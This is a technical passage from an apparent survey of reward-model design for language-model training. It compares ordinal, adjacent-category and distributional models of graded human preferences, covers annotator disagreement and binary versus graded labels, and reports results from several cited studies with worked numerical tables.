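Agresti fitted both families to a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs. The secretaries used seven grades, from strong preference for one ribbon to strong preference for the other, and each ribbon received 120 ratings. The totals below are sums of the published counts. The rewards are Agresti's estimates, doubled in the adjacent-category column to match the units of d.

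| Ribbon | Sum of signed grades | Reward, adjacent-category | Reward, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +131 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 5 | +38 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1 | +20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −27 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −162 | −0.68 | −1.05 |

The adjacent-category rewards are almost proportional to the totals. This depends on every pair having the same number of ratings. In an uneven design, a ribbon could get a high total from comparisons with weak opponents, and the model would correct for that.

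The threshold rewards are larger because the two families measure the gap in different units, but both families put the ribbons in the same order. Neither fits clearly better. Agresti's measure of misfit, which should be near 53 for a correct model, is 48.2 for the adjacent-category model and 49.8 for logistic thresholds.

The secretaries chose "moderate" 135 times out of 300 and "mild" only 52 times. Both families can fit this uneven use. The threshold model makes the interval for "mild" 0.46 wide and the one for "moderate" 1.57 wide, while the adjacent-category model gives "mild" less than half the weight of "moderate" in f. The even spacing in the adjacent-category model therefore restricts only how fast the odds change with the gap, and doesn't require people to use the grades equally often.

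Agresti also estimated the spacing from the data and got grade values of 0, 1.93, 2.32 and 3 in place of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The odds of a mild preference for ribbon 3 over ribbon 4, against the reverse, rose from 3.4 to 8.1, and the odds for a strong preference fell from 38.9 to 25.9. But the two extra parameters reduced the measure of misfit by only 2.6, which could easily be chance. The experiment's 300 ratings are too few to show whether the steps are even.

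A second experiment tests the assumption that labels are independent. Agresti had 53 students rate all three pairings of Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi on a five-grade scale. When he treated the ratings as independent, the test statistic for any difference between the drinks was 7.79, above the usual cut-off of 5.99. When he allowed for dependence between ratings by the same student, it fell to 3.41, so the apparent preference for some drinks was no longer statistically significant. Treating labels as independent could likewise overstate the evidence for a preference in reward-model datasets.

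### From grades to sliders

Nothing in the formula requires k to be a whole number. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, let the rating r take any value in a chosen range and write

p(r) ∝ f(r) × e^(rt)

where t is the difference between two scores. They call f the root law. It is the distribution of ratings for two equally good items, and once someone has chosen it, the whole model follows. In the binary case they code a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so their t is half of d.

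They developed the theory for Tournesol, where a rating in the middle of the slider originally had no effect on the scores. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues left the remedy to future research. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, describe the system that the platform has used since September 2023. Ratings now run from −10 to 10, and dividing by 10 gives an r between −1 and 1. The root law is uniform, which turns the loss for one rating into

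loss = log(sinh(t)/t) − rt

The hyperbolic sine, sinh(t), is (e^t − e^(−t))/2. The first term is smallest at t = 0 and grows in both directions, so a middle rating now pulls the two scores together. Tournesol also adds a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores, equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The next table gives the score difference that minimises the loss for a single comparison.

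| Slider | Old loss | New loss without the prior | New loss with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | no finite value | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 5 | no finite value | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| 9 | no finite value | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| 10 | no finite value | no finite value | 10.0 |

The uniform root law is hard to believe as a description of people, because it makes two equally good videos as likely to get a 10 as a 0. Fageot and colleagues also list a root law proportional to 1 − r², under which equally good videos mostly get ratings near the middle. With this law and no prior, a rating of 5 corresponds to a score difference of 3.1 instead of 1.8, and a rating of 1 to 0.5 instead of 0.3. Most of the change stretches the whole scale, so the root law should affect the ranking of videos much less than it affects the size of their scores. Fageot and colleagues leave a general analysis of its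 influence open.

Using one root law for everybody would bring back the problem of contributors who use the slider differently. The *Solidago* system therefore fits a separate set of scores for each contributor, then puts them on a common scale using a reference group. This group consists of the 100 contributors who have compared the most videos, among those with enough trust from other users. The system rescales each other contributor's scores using the videos that both they and the reference group have rated.

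### What the theory guarantees

Fageot and colleagues prove three main results for scores estimated with a Gaussian prior. First, there is always exactly one best set of scores, and standard algorithms find it quickly. Second, raising one of an item's ratings while all other ratings stay the same always raises that item's score. Third, if ratings have a fixed maximum, changing or adding one comparison can move the scores only by a limited amount.

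When someone adds a comparison, A's score rises only if the new rating is higher than the average the model predicts for that pair. If that average is 5 in A's favour and a volunteer gives a 3, A's score falls even though A won, which can never happen under plain Bradley-Terry.

The limit on the effect of one comparison is loose in practice. It grows with the variance of the prior, and with Tournesol's weak prior it is more than 100 points, whereas a single comparison graded 10 between two otherwise unrated videos separates them by only 10 points. To protect against hostile users, the platform relies mainly on other measures, such as trust scores and limited voting rights.

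The guarantee of a single best solution matters less for language models, because it applies when each item has its own freely adjustable score. A neural reward model computes scores from shared weights, and its loss can have many local minima in those weights whichever formula the developer uses.

In their paper, Fageot and colleagues test the general model only in simulations. They created 500 items with known scores, gave each pair a 20% chance of being compared, and generated the ratings from the uniform model itself. Estimates improved as the number of grades grew, and approached those from a continuous slider. Tournesol chose 21 positions as a compromise between precision and ease of use. Because the simulated raters followed the model exactly, the result can't show that people use 21 grades well. Each item also had about 100 comparisons, far more than a response gets in a preference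 dataset.

### Choosing between the two families

The adjacent-category model is the simpler choice when the grades on the form are meant to be evenly spaced, or when the data are averages or slider positions. In code, it is an ordinary classifier whose score for grade k is log f(k) + kd/2. The weights in f can be in any order, so they can be trained without the ordering constraint that cut points need.

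If f is learned, however, the scale can again grow without limit. When log f(k) is −ck² and every gap equals 4c times its label, the probability of every label approaches 1 as c increases. Fixing f in advance, as Tournesol does, prevents this for the middle grades. Otherwise the developer needs a penalty, as with learned cut points.

Threshold models suit rating forms whose grades cover ranges of different sizes, because each cut can move separately. They also make it easier to combine datasets. Removing a cut merges two grades without changing the meaning of d, so a seven-grade dataset and a binary one can share a reward model. But merging grades in the adjacent-category model changes the scale. In the five-grade example, binarising the labels and dropping the ties turns a true gap of 1 into a fitted gap of 1.34, and a gap of 3 into 4.07.

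Mistaken labels also do less damage in a threshold model. If a pair has a large gap in favour of A and an annotator misreads the scale and answers −3, the likelihood loss pushes the gap down with a slope of at most 1, whereas the slope can approach 3 in the seven-grade adjacent-category model.

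## Reward models that output a distribution

The ordered-threshold and adjacent-category models give each response one reward, and both assume that annotators' judgments vary by the same amount on every pair. A distributional reward model drops that assumption by giving each response a probability for every quality grade. It then predicts the outcome of a comparison from the two responses' probabilities.

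### Comparing two sets of grades

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, call their version the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM). A language model receives a prompt that contains the response and some scoring criteria and ends with "Score:". Its next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9, rescaled to sum to 1, are the probabilities of the nine grades, so OPRM needs no extra output layer.

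OPRM treats the grades of A and B as independent draws. The probability that A wins is a sum over all grades i:

P(A wins) = sum of P(A has grade i) × P(B has a grade below i)

Here is an example with five grades.

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 3.9 |
| Response B | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3.0 |

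A wins with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. The grades are equal with probability 0.21, and B wins with probability 0.17. A's win probability can be split by degree of strength into 0.27 for a lead of exactly one grade and 0.35 for a lead of at least two.

If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.62. The 21% chance of equal grades therefore raises the loss in the same way as the 17% chance that B wins. The loss for a tie label could be −log 0.21, but Chen and colleagues train only on pairs with a winner.

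### The link to Bradley-Terry

Chen and colleagues prove that if quality is a continuous score instead of a grade, the comparison reduces to Bradley-Terry under the assumption discussed earlier, that annotators perceive the reward gap plus standard logistic noise. The nine-grade version can only approximate Bradley-Terry because its scores have a highest and a lowest value.

Under these conditions the spread is fixed, so only a large gap can make a win nearly certain. OPRM can narrow the spread instead. For the consensus pair, in which everyone finds A slightly better, it can put all of A's probability on grade 4 and all of B's on grade 3. A then always wins by a single grade, and the loss is zero.

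However, placing A on 5 and B on 1 also gives a loss of zero, so a binary label can't distinguish the two solutions. Chen and colleagues' derivation shows that moving a little of A's probability from grade k to the next grade up lowers the loss only in proportion to B's probability at grade k. Training therefore stops moving the two distributions apart once they no longer overlap. This is weaker than their claim that training drives the chosen response towards the top grade and the rejected one towards the bottom.

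### Adding coarse quality labels

To tie the grades to absolute quality, the researchers label each response "good", "normal" or "bad", which stand for grades 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. In the simplest version, a pair with a good chosen response and a bad rejected one has the loss

−log[P(chosen in 7–9) × P(rejected in 1–3)]

If both responses are good, the chosen one must have the higher grade within 7–9. The labels give some information about the strength of a preference, because a good response is at least four grades above a bad one but may be only one above a normal one.

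This loss does not favor a grade of 9 over a 7. The full method, Region Flooding Tuning, accepts a wider, triangular set of grade combinations, so that higher grades for the chosen response lower the loss again. Without this step, accuracy on one benchmark fell by 1.0 to 2.9%.

For general data, GPT-4o rated the responses on several qualities, and the researchers converted its average rating into one of the three labels. They then marked wrong answers to math and coding questions as "bad". For role-play dialogues, six people assigned the labels directly, and a label counted only if at least two agreed.

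### Benchmarks and a fairer comparison

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 130,000 preference pairs. The 32-billion-parameter model did best, and the table compares it with some of the baselines. In PPE Correctness, a reward model has to pick a correct answer from 32 responses. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
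|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (Bradley-Terry) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| OPRM, 32B | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| OPRM, 32B, with quality labels | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

Chen and colleagues claim an improvement of 2.9 to 7.4% over earlier reward models. Those figures match the gaps between OPRM's score of 74.2 and the scores of the best and worst public models in their comparison, which have different base models and training data. The same Qwen model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scored only 1.1 to 2.1% lower on each benchmark, which is the better estimate of what the distribution adds.

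The role-play experiment also includes a weighted Bradley-Terry loss. Chen and colleagues call it a margin loss, but the formula multiplies the loss by 10, 3 or 1 depending on how far apart the two quality labels are. Each score is the average of pair accuracy and three measures of picking out good or bad responses.

| Loss | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
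| Bradley-Terry with weights | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| OPRM | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| OPRM with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Weights did about as well as plain OPRM, which doesn't use the quality labels. When OPRM used the same labels, it was ahead by 1.2 and 2.3 points. Part of that lead may come from the test, since three of the four measures depend on whether a response is good or bad in absolute terms, which is what Region Flooding Tuning trains for.

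The tuned model mostly gave grades of 7–9 to 100 responses that experts considered good and 1–3 to 100 that they considered bad. Because these grades are on an absolute scale, a developer could use them to reject every response to a prompt, which isn't possible with Bradley-Terry scores.

### Pairs that divide annotators

Chen and colleagues also argue that a distribution over grades can capture disagreement, because it can have several peaks. But each of their training pairs has one preference, so the model can infer disagreement only from similar pairs. *Diverging Preferences* instead trains on every annotator's answer.

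The study covers MultiPref as well as HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better, and at least one had a significant preference, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also count disagreements between slight preferences and find opposing answers in 45.6% of MultiPref pairs.

Most of these disagreements don't look like mistakes. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response has 356 words and the other 53, much like the polarised pair.

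Reward models with a single output treat pairs that divide annotators much like pairs with a clear winner. The study trained a regression model on HelpSteer2's averaged ratings and measured the gap between the scores it predicted for the two responses in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 on agreed ties and 1.34 on pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. The researchers report the same problem with Bradley-Terry models, even when each annotator's label was a separate training example.

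### A mean and a variance for each response

The alternative in *Diverging Preferences* predicts two numbers per response, a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. The reward that an annotator perceives is a draw from a normal distribution with these values. The difference between two responses is then also normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators judging similar responses similarly. During training, the researchers set ρ to the share of annotators who declared a tie multiplied by a constant chosen on development data.

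The hand-set cuts mentioned earlier, at ±0.5 and ±1.5, turn this difference into probabilities for five grades, and training fits those probabilities to the annotators' answers. The next table shows why the variance matters, using illustrative means and spreads (standard deviations of the difference).

| Pair | Mean, spread | A significantly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
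| Everyone says "tie" | 0, 0.2 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Consensus pair | 1, 0.2 | 1% | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Polarised pair | 2.5, 10 | 54% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 34% |

If raters split exactly evenly on the polarised pair, Bradley-Terry would give it a gap of 0, the same as a pair that everyone finds equal. A reward model that outputs a distribution gives the two pairs different spreads. It also handles the consensus pair, which a threshold model with a fixed spread could not.

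The study tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Accuracy is the share of annotators' choices that a model predicts correctly. AUROC measures how well a model detects pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other; a score of 0.5 is chance. For models that output a single reward per response, the researchers treated a small gap between the two rewards as the sign of disagreement.

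| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, direction only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, strength labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-grade classifier | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Strength labels and ties let the model detect disagreement without losing accuracy. The direction-only version follows earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues and assumes independent rewards, so the two versions differ in more than their labels. The direction-only version's accuracy on MultiPref is also close to chance, which suggests that its training went badly.

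The best detector predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 for a single response, much as OPRM does, but is trained on human ratings instead of pairs. It marks a response as divisive when both a 1 and a 5 are likely. It is still far from reliable, with an AUROC of 0.648, which means it ranks a polarised pair above an agreed one only about 65% of the time.

The researchers used this classifier to look for unfair questions in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. Of the 50 prompts the classifier ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. The judge preferred compliance every time, although people disagree about such cases.

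### What fixes the scale

Binary choices determine only the ratio of a reward gap to its spread, so multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Strength labels with fixed cutoffs set the scale, because doubling the rewards would turn slight preferences into significant ones.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* instead uses two thresholds on the quality of individual responses. The shares of people who place a response above each threshold are enough to calculate the mean and standard deviation of its reward. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the upper one, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

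In the experiments, a reward model or a language-model judge scored each response, and the researchers converted the score to "good", "normal" or "bad". A single label per response doesn't show how much people disagree about it. The network can learn a spread only from similar responses with different labels, so the fitted variance may reflect how hard the judge is to predict more than how much people disagree.

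The extra labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model scored 80.4% with these labels and 73.2% without them, while Bradley-Terry with vote shares as soft labels scored 71.7%. On PPE Preference, however, Bradley-Terry scored 59.3% and the mean-and-variance model with the extra labels scored 58.2%. Neither baseline received the extra labels, so much of the gain on RewardBench could come from the additional supervision.

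### Opinions with two peaks

A normal distribution has one peak, so it can fit the polarised pair only by spreading out until little probability remains in the middle. A distribution with two peaks would describe such a pair better. Wang, He and colleagues report that 28.2% of responses in HelpSteer2 have helpfulness ratings in separate clusters, and that 24.3% have both low and high ratings.

OPRM's grade distributions can have two peaks, but because it treats the two responses' grades as independent, it can predict ties that no annotator reported. Suppose that 60% of annotators give the long response a 5 and the short one a 1, while the other 40% do the reverse. Even with the correct distribution for each response, drawing the grades independently makes them equal 48% of the time. This problem disappears if annotators disagree about only one response. If everyone gives the short response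 a 3, the model correctly predicts a 60/40 split with no ties.

The diffusion model in Wang, He and colleagues' paper doesn't assume any shape for the distribution. A small network starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a reward remains. Repeating this 32 times produces a sample of possible rewards. The samples had several peaks for 37.6% of responses whose human helpfulness ratings lay within one point of each other, and for 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The model's output therefore partly reflects disagreement, but it also has several peaks for many responses on which people nearly agree.

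*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) also suggests that predicting disagreement is hard. The predicted variances clustered in the middle of the range, and models barely distinguished moderate from high disagreement. Some models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings tracked human variance better than models trained on the variance itself, which agrees with the classifier's lead in *Diverging Preferences*.

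### Labels, computing and a single reward

Outputting a distribution requires modest extra computing. OPRM trained in 6.9 hours, compared with 7.3 hours for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size, and scored responses faster because it could run on standard language-model software. A mean-and-variance model needs one more output, while the diffusion model needs an additional network and repeated sampling.

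Labels are the larger expense. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of a preference share estimated from m annotators as p(1 − p)/m. If the true share is 60%, an estimate from five annotators has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 96 annotators. MultiPref collected four labels for each of 10,000 pairs, which would have been enough to label 40,000 pairs once. Absolute ratings avoid some of this cost, but existing preference datasets often lack them.

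Reinforcement learning still needs one number per response, so the developer has to decide how to treat disagreement. If 60% of people grade one response 5 and 40% grade it 1, while everyone grades another response 3, the averages are 3.4 and 3, so ranking by average favours the divisive response. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average, as Wang, He and colleagues do in one experiment, lowers the first score to 2.6 and reverses the order.

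That penalty improved the diffusion model's choice of the best response in every test, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* also found that selecting responses by a cautious reward, taken from the lower part of each response's reward distribution, gave better responses. A separate reward model with a single output scored those responses, so the result can't show whether people in the minority were better served.

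## When binary labels do as well or better

Ordinal and distributional models are designed to use more of an annotator's answer than which item they preferred. If the ordered-threshold model is true, a short calculation shows that the rest of the answer adds little information on close pairs.

### What a grade adds to a vote

Fisher information measures how much we can learn about the reward gap d from a label. The log-probability of each possible label changes with d, and a steep slope means that a small change in d makes the label much more or less likely. Fisher information is the average squared slope, weighted by each label's probability. With n independent labels on a pair, the best estimate of d has a standard error of about 1/√(n × information).

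For a binary label, the slope is 1 − σ(d) if A wins and −σ(d) if B wins, so the information is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)). The information shrinks as the pair becomes more lopsided, because nearly everyone then gives the same answer. The table compares the binary label with the seven-grade model from earlier, whose cuts lie at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and with a form that records only A, B or a tie. The comparison assumes that the developer knows the cuts.

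| True gap | Forced choice | A, B or tie | Seven grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

An annotator who reported the exact perceived difference would supply 0.33 at every gap, so seven grades lose very little.

For an evenly matched pair, 100 grades estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.20 for 100 forced choices. At a gap of 3, the errors are 0.19 and 0.47. But 95% of annotators choose A at that gap, so a few binary labels are enough to establish the order, and the grades mainly show how far ahead A is. A network that shares its weights across pairs might use that information to rank other pairs better. More binary labels can also make up for their lower precision, which may be why Meta no longer needed a margin for Llama 3 after collecting more data.

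Reducing graded preferences to binary labels cannot add information. A method for graded data can always discard the strengths, so the best such method is at least as good as the best method for binary labels. This is guaranteed only if the model is correct and the method makes full use of the data.

### A theorem in favour of signs

Xu and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this. Their model has labels from −K to K without a 0. In its Bradley-Terry form, the probabilities are

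- σ(d) × q(k) for a label of strength k in favour of A
- σ(−d) × q(k) for a label of strength k in favour of B

Here q(k) is the share of all labels that have strength k. The direction of a label follows the Bradley-Terry model, while its strength comes from the same distribution for every pair, however large the gap between the two responses. People who choose the worse response are therefore as likely to call it "much better" as people who choose the better one.

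The model is motivated by basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback, where large differences are rarer than small ones. This pattern supports a q(k) that falls as k rises, but not the assumption that strength is independent of the gap, because a threshold model produces the same pattern if most pairs are close.

Xu and colleagues rank items by a counting method, which adds up each item's labels over all its comparisons. They compare the totals from graded labels with the totals from only the labels' signs, where every label counts as +1 or −1.

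With two items and many labels, the chance of ranking them correctly depends on the mean of a single label divided by its standard deviation. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and strengths 1 and 3 are equally common. The error rates below use the normal approximation.

| | Mean label | Standard deviation | Wrong order, 100 labels | Wrong order, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 0.2 | 0.98 | 2.1% | 0.002% |
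| Grades | 0.4 | 2.20 | 3.5% | 0.014% |

Using grades instead of signs doubles the mean but more than doubles the standard deviation. The error rate with grades is 1.7 times the rate with signs at 100 labels and about six times at 400. Xu and colleagues prove that this ratio grows without limit as the number of labels increases, and that the same holds for rankings of many items.

The increase in labels is more modest. In this example, the total of grades needs 26% more labels to be as reliable as the total of signs. By their worst-case formula, a form with three strengths in each direction needs at most a third more labels on close pairs, while one with ten strengths could need three times as many.

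In simulations with 40 items and four strengths, totals of signs misordered fewer pairs than totals of grades in every setting. With only two items, grades did better in small samples, but signs did better as the number of labels grew. The advantage of grades in small samples seems to come from the scoring rule, which counts a total of exactly zero as a failure. With 50 labels and a true split of 52.5 to 47.5, signs total zero about one time in ten, and grades about one time in fifty. If these ties were broken with a coin flip, signs would do better even there.

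### Why the theorem holds

In Xu and colleagues' model, q(k) doesn't depend on the gap d, so the strength of a label carries no information about the gap, and a grade has the same Fisher information as its sign. Maximum likelihood would therefore give the same estimate from the grades as from the signs. The theorem instead compares two totals, one of which includes the strengths, which are pure noise in this model.

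Under other models, the total of grades does better than the total of signs. In the adjacent-category model, it contains all the information the labels give about the gap. In a threshold model with no tie category and cuts at 0, ±1.5 and ±3, it needs about 19% fewer labels to order two closely matched items equally reliably. The theorem therefore gives a reason not to treat grades as numbers when they may be noise, but it doesn't show that a well-fitted ordinal model would do worse than a binary one.

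Xu and colleagues also tested the two totals on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from 1 to 5. They kept films with at least 200 ratings. For each pair of films, they subtracted one rating from the other for every user who had rated both. They computed both totals from 70% of these differences and predicted which film each remaining user had rated higher. Over 100 random splits, the total of the signs predicted better, with a t-statistic of 18.6.

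That statistic shows a consistent difference but not necessarily a large one, and it probably overstates the certainty, since many film pairs share users and films. The test also favours signs over grades, because it scores predictions by which film the majority prefers and ignores how strongly. Suppose 60% of users rate one film a point higher and 40% rate the other three points higher. Adding up the signs puts the first film ahead and adding up the grades puts the second ahead, but only the first prediction counts as mostly correct.

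### Testing whether strength tracks the gap

Data with several independent labels per pair could show which model fits people better. Under Xu and colleagues' model, "much better" should make up the same share of the votes for A whether annotators split evenly or nearly all choose A. Under the threshold model with cuts at 0, ±1.5 and ±3, that share should rise from 9% on an evenly split pair to 51% on a pair where 95% choose A. Among the few who choose B on the second pair, only 5% should rate it "much better".

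MultiPref is suitable for such a test because it has four labels per pair. According to *ResponseRank*, two come from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, and each records whether the preference was clear or slight. One could compare how often annotators say "clear" on pairs where all four agree and on pairs where they split two against two. The comparison should treat each annotator's labels separately, because some people use "clear" more freely than others. Polarised pairs would still be a problem, since annotators express strong preferences on both sides and these pairs fit neither model.

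The Llama 2 results are evidence against complete independence between preference strength and the gap. If the two were unrelated, a reward model trained on direction alone should predict all grades about equally well, but Meta's model predicted strong preferences much more accurately than weak ones. In this respect, human labels resemble the threshold model more than Xu and colleagues' model. But NVIDIA's annotators agreed only moderately with each other, which shows that the labels are also very noisy, so grades treated as evenly spaced numbers could still do worse than direction alone in some datasets.

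### Weak pairs: drop them or train differently

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested whether the weak preferences that developers often drop harm DPO. They used UltraFeedback and measured the strength of each preference as the difference between a language model's ratings of the two responses. They sorted the pairs into three groups by strength and trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The strongest pairs gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the weakest gave the worst.

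One possible reason is likelihood displacement. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is more likely when the two responses are very similar.

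The MixDPO method runs DPO on the pairs in order from strongest to weakest, then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the weakest 7,387. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the chosen response and does not use the rejected one. The table compares MixDPO with DPO on all pairs and with SelectiveDPO, which drops difficult pairs. All figures are for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
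|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO scored nearly four points below plain DPO on Arena-Hard, although Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all three benchmarks. With Mistral 7B, MixDPO beat plain DPO on every measure.

The result also depends heavily on which pairs count as weak. When the researchers moved the threshold so that 18,653 pairs went to supervised fine-tuning, the length-corrected score fell to 6.5%. With 30,653 pairs it fell to 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. When they swapped the weakest tenth of the data with the next weakest tenth, the score fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. The researchers consider this robust because 8.7% is close to the other methods' scores. It could equally mean that the gain requires choosing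 exactly the right pairs, or that scores vary a lot between runs. Training differences may also contribute to the gain, since the plain DPO model came from another team.

The study gives fairly good evidence that weak pairs are a poor fit for plain DPO, and much weaker evidence that supervised fine-tuning is the best use for them. It doesn't test soft labels or ordered thresholds. It also doesn't support collecting only binary labels, because MixDPO needs some measure of strength to separate the weak pairs from the rest.

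### Asking a different question

Binarising existing grades can't add information, but asking people a binary question might, because they may answer it more carefully or more quickly. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 100 people either to give every item a number or to say which of two items had the higher number. They then converted the first group's numbers into comparisons.

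| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
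| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items had a lower error rate than scoring them in every task, though for taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, "error" means disagreement between people. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by first scoring each one in their heads. The times exaggerate the difference in effort, since pairing the items presumably halved the number of answers.

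These results favor comparing items over scoring them separately, but they don't directly test graded comparisons. An annotator who says that A is slightly better than B is still comparing the two, while also reporting the strength of the preference.

That extra answer seems to add little time. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators said that naming a payment took them only a little longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) timed a more demanding task, in which annotators also marked passages in both responses. They took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. Annotators probably spend most of their time carefully reading the two long responses in either case.

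If grading takes 10% longer than binary labeling and the threshold model is true, grades still provide about 17% more information per hour on evenly matched pairs. But this advantage would disappear if thinking about strength made annotators' perceptions of the difference about 8% noisier. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in a small pilot, using questions with known answers, before choosing a format. For preferences, a developer could instead have one group grade the pairs and another give binary labels for the same pairs, then check which group's members agree more often on which item is better.

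### Ranking responses and sizing rewards

The value of strength labels also depends on how the developer uses the reward model. If only the order of the rewards matters, as Sun and colleagues argue, a classifier that predicts the order is enough, even if its choice probabilities are inaccurate.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one.

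Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the rewards. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty strength β is 1. The best policy then produces the third response 67% of the time. If the third response's reward is 5 instead, the order stays the same, but the figure rises to 98%. DPO also depends on reward size, since its reward gap determines how far the response probabilities move from the reference.

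Razin and colleagues show that the size of the differences between rewards also affects the speed of training. They define reward variance as the variance of rewards across the policy's responses to a prompt. If likely responses all get nearly the same reward, the policy has little to learn from, even if the rewards rank them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time that doubles when the average variance falls to an eighth of its value.

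In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B by reinforcement learning with several reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people's true preferences. They put all rewards on a common scale so that differences in variance came from the spacing between rewards and not from their units.

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
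|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Over the first few passes through the data, training on a learned reward model could even work better than training on the true reward. Accuracy matters more in longer training, where improvement from the learned reward models stopped sooner and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited their mistakes.

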